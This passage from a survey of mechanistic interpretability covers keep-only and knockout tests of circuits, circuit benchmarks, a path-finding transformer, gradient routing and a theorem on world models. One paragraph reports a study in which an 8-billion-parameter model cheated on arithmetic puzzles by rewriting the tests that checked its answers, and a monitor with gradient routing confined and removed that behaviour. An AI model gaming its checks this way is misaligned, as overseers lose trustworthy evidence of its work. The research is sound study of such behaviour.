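### Keeping the part and losing the rest

Instead of removing a candidate part, researchers can keep it and replace the activity of everything else. Passing this keep-only test shows that the part is sufficient, at least in those artificial conditions, whereas a knockout tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other:

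| Role of part A | Does removing A stop the behavior? | Does A produce the behavior alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole job | Yes | Yes |
| Needs part B as well | Yes | No |
| Has an interchangeable backup, B | No | Yes |
| Plays no role | No | No |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy network to show how two ways of searching for a small circuit can each miss part of the full mechanism. In this network, one step needs both A₁ and A₂, another needs either A₃ or A₄, and the output adds the two steps together. The smallest circuit that works alone contains A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. The smallest set whose removal does the most damage contains A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂.

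One remedy is to run the usual patching experiment in both directions. Corrupting one part of a normal run reveals parts that are needed together. Restoring one part of a corrupted run reveals backups, because either of two interchangeable parts can bring the behavior back. But testing single heads still misses a module in which any two of five heads are enough, because neither corrupting one head nor restoring one changes the behavior.

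The evidence that a circuit performs a task is more convincing when the circuit works without the rest of the network and deleting it harms performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuits still worked when the researchers set the rest of the network to its average activations, and deleting the circuits severely harmed performance.

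One of these circuits estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on longer lists. A correct prediction about the intact model is valuable because it doesn't depend on how a damaged network behaves.

Transplanting a part into another network is a stricter version of the keep-only test, because the part has to work in new surroundings. *Beyond Learning* (2026) moved modules between related language models and found that the recipient's answers shifted toward the donor's. It presents this as evidence that the relevant computation is concentrated in a few modules. But an ordinary model and a version of it trained to follow instructions share many abilities, so a transplanted module might only activate an ability the recipient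 already had. For planning, the most informative recipient would be a network that can read the board but can't plan.

### Networks whose answer is known

All these tests would be easier to trust if researchers could try them on networks where they already know the right answer. One way to make such a network is with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains. These weights look unlike those of a trained network, so the InterpBench benchmark uses new transformers trained to carry out the same computation in the same places, with more natural weights.

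Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the keep-only score on ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models. They swapped some parts of a known or previously published circuit for others to make many circuits of the same size. They then compared pairs of altered circuits on the usual score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, and on how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts (or, for the year task, a valid answer).

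The score often preferred the circuit that did worse on new prompts, and the rate depended on what replaced the rest of the network:

| Task in a language model | Activity from other prompts | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

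The score was also unreliable for some planted circuits. On one InterpBench task, with the rest of the network set to zero, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. The higher-ranked circuits agreed with the full model an average of 61 percentage points less often than the alternatives. Among circuits found by four automatic methods in the language models, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when activity outside the circuit was replaced with activity from other prompts, the least disruptive replacement in the table.

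Geng and colleagues blame the altered surroundings of the kept parts. Gregory raised the same objection to lesion experiments, which remove the part being studied instead of keeping only that part. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong preferences, but Geng and colleagues had selected both the cases and the signals. They also used a keep-only test, with activity from other prompts, to decide which circuit was better. The results therefore show that two ways of scoring a circuit often disagree, but not how often the better-scoring circuit is the true mechanism.

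Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, rank the methods that find circuits. For a circuit C in a network N, they calculate

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A circuit that matches the full network scores 1. One that leaves out a counterweight may score 1.3, because nothing holds the right answer back. One of MIB's measures rewards this, while another penalizes any distance from 1. Both average over circuits of many sizes.

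The methods that did best on MIB either estimate each part's effect from gradients or learn which parts to keep. But testing how well the network works when only the circuit is kept can't show whether a method finds backups, since a circuit without them scores just as well. MIB also includes a network with a planted circuit, where researchers can check whether a method ranks the right connections above the others.

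The choice of reference circuit can change which methods look good. *S^3martCirc* (2026) measured how much of the hand-found circuit for filling in missing names each method recovered. The paper's own method recovered substantially more than methods that learn which components to keep, even when those methods could select up to 200 components. Those methods may have failed, or they may have found other circuits that work, since GPT-2 has many for this task.

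### A path-finder taken apart

Researchers can also let a small network learn a task and then work out its whole algorithm. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) did this for a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer. The model received a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-node tree, a goal and the root, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It got 99.7% of 15,000 new trees exactly right.

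The network works backward from the goal. Its first layer attaches each node's parent to that node's position in the list. Each later layer can then climb one level by looking up the current node and copying its parent. With six layers, it can climb five levels before writing the next node. Hobbhahn and Peigné expected this kind of limit in feed-forward networks.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped a head's output between trees that had the same node at the level the head was supposed to reach. If the account is right, the swap should change nothing, even though the trees differ in other ways. For paths of up to five steps, performance stayed close to 100% of normal. This test shows which information the head supplies, whereas a knockout would have shown only that the head mattered.

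On longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once and stores the partial paths at spare positions in the text. Replacing the activity at those positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps but a large effect on paths of more than five. An experimenter who tested only short paths would conclude that the stored paths did nothing. The last two heads also use a heuristic that favors nodes with further branches.

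The network finds paths without a separate planning module, because each layer contributes a step. It is less clear whether this counts as search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that going down the tree means choosing between branches, but going up requires no choice because every node has only one parent. The network reaches the right answer without scoring alternative routes. A larger network with a less tidy task may be much harder to analyze.

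### Training a function into place

Researchers can also know where a function sits by choosing its location before training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that lets researchers choose which parts of a network can learn from which examples. The whole network still processes every example, but the training signal from the chosen examples reaches only the chosen parts.

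Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. When a label showed which kind the agent had reached, only the module for that kind learned from the attempt. After training, using the diamond module alone steered the agent toward diamonds. With labels available for 5% of targets, the method worked about as well as others with six times as many labels.

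The labels don't have to cover every example, apparently because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen part has learned something useful, it also helps on similar unlabeled examples, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

Even a function that researchers have deliberately confined to one part of a network can be hard to recognize from a knockout. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons. Removing those neurons raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the damage at first looked general. The larger effect on biology appeared only after brief retraining on ordinary text and two biology examples, when the remaining increases were 0.18 on biology texts and 0.03 on ordinary text.

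Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to a model with 8 billion parameters that could cheat on arithmetic puzzles by rewriting the tests that checked its answers. They added two sets of neurons. When a monitor detected cheating, training on that attempt updated only one of the sets. By the end of training, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but removing that set reduced cheating to almost zero and left the model better at the puzzles than before training.

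The most informative comparison is with a model that had the same two sets of neurons but no routing. Removing the same set from that model still left it cheating in about 22% of attempts, so the near-complete localization came from the routing, not from the architecture alone. This is good evidence that training can put a behavior in a removable part, but it gives no reason to expect planning to become localized without routing. Routing can also make training less efficient. In one comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained with the original method ended with about the same error as a conventionally trained model had reached after a fifth of its training.

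Routing can also confine a behavior to a known part of a network, so that the results of other experiments can be checked against a known answer. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) used routing to do this in a real language model, confining a behavior to a known set of components. The full set may fail a keep-only test even when some of its subsets pass, because it can include components that suppress the behavior once the components outside the set are removed. Researchers could similarly train a network with a planner in a known place and a known number of backups, then check whether knockouts find the planner.

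### A world model, but where?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network must hold a world model somewhere if it can pursue many different multi-step goals. A world model here means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

The proof works by extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent must bet on whether the door will open at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. Repeating the choice with other cutoffs shows where the agent switches, which reveals roughly how often the lever opens the door.

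If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the extracted estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For an outcome with a probability of 50% and an agent that never falls short, the error is at most 0.10 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Agents whose goals involve only the immediate result of their next action don't need a world model.

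The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't. It doesn't apply directly to the chess and Sokoban networks, because each pursues only one goal. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

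The theorem also can't show where in a network the model is. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so two agents that always make the same choices yield the same model, even if one has a separate planner and the other is a table of memorized moves. But the theorem does help to interpret a null knockout. If an agent can still achieve a wide range of multi-step goals after losing a part, the remaining network must contain a world model, so the removed part can't have been the only place that held one.
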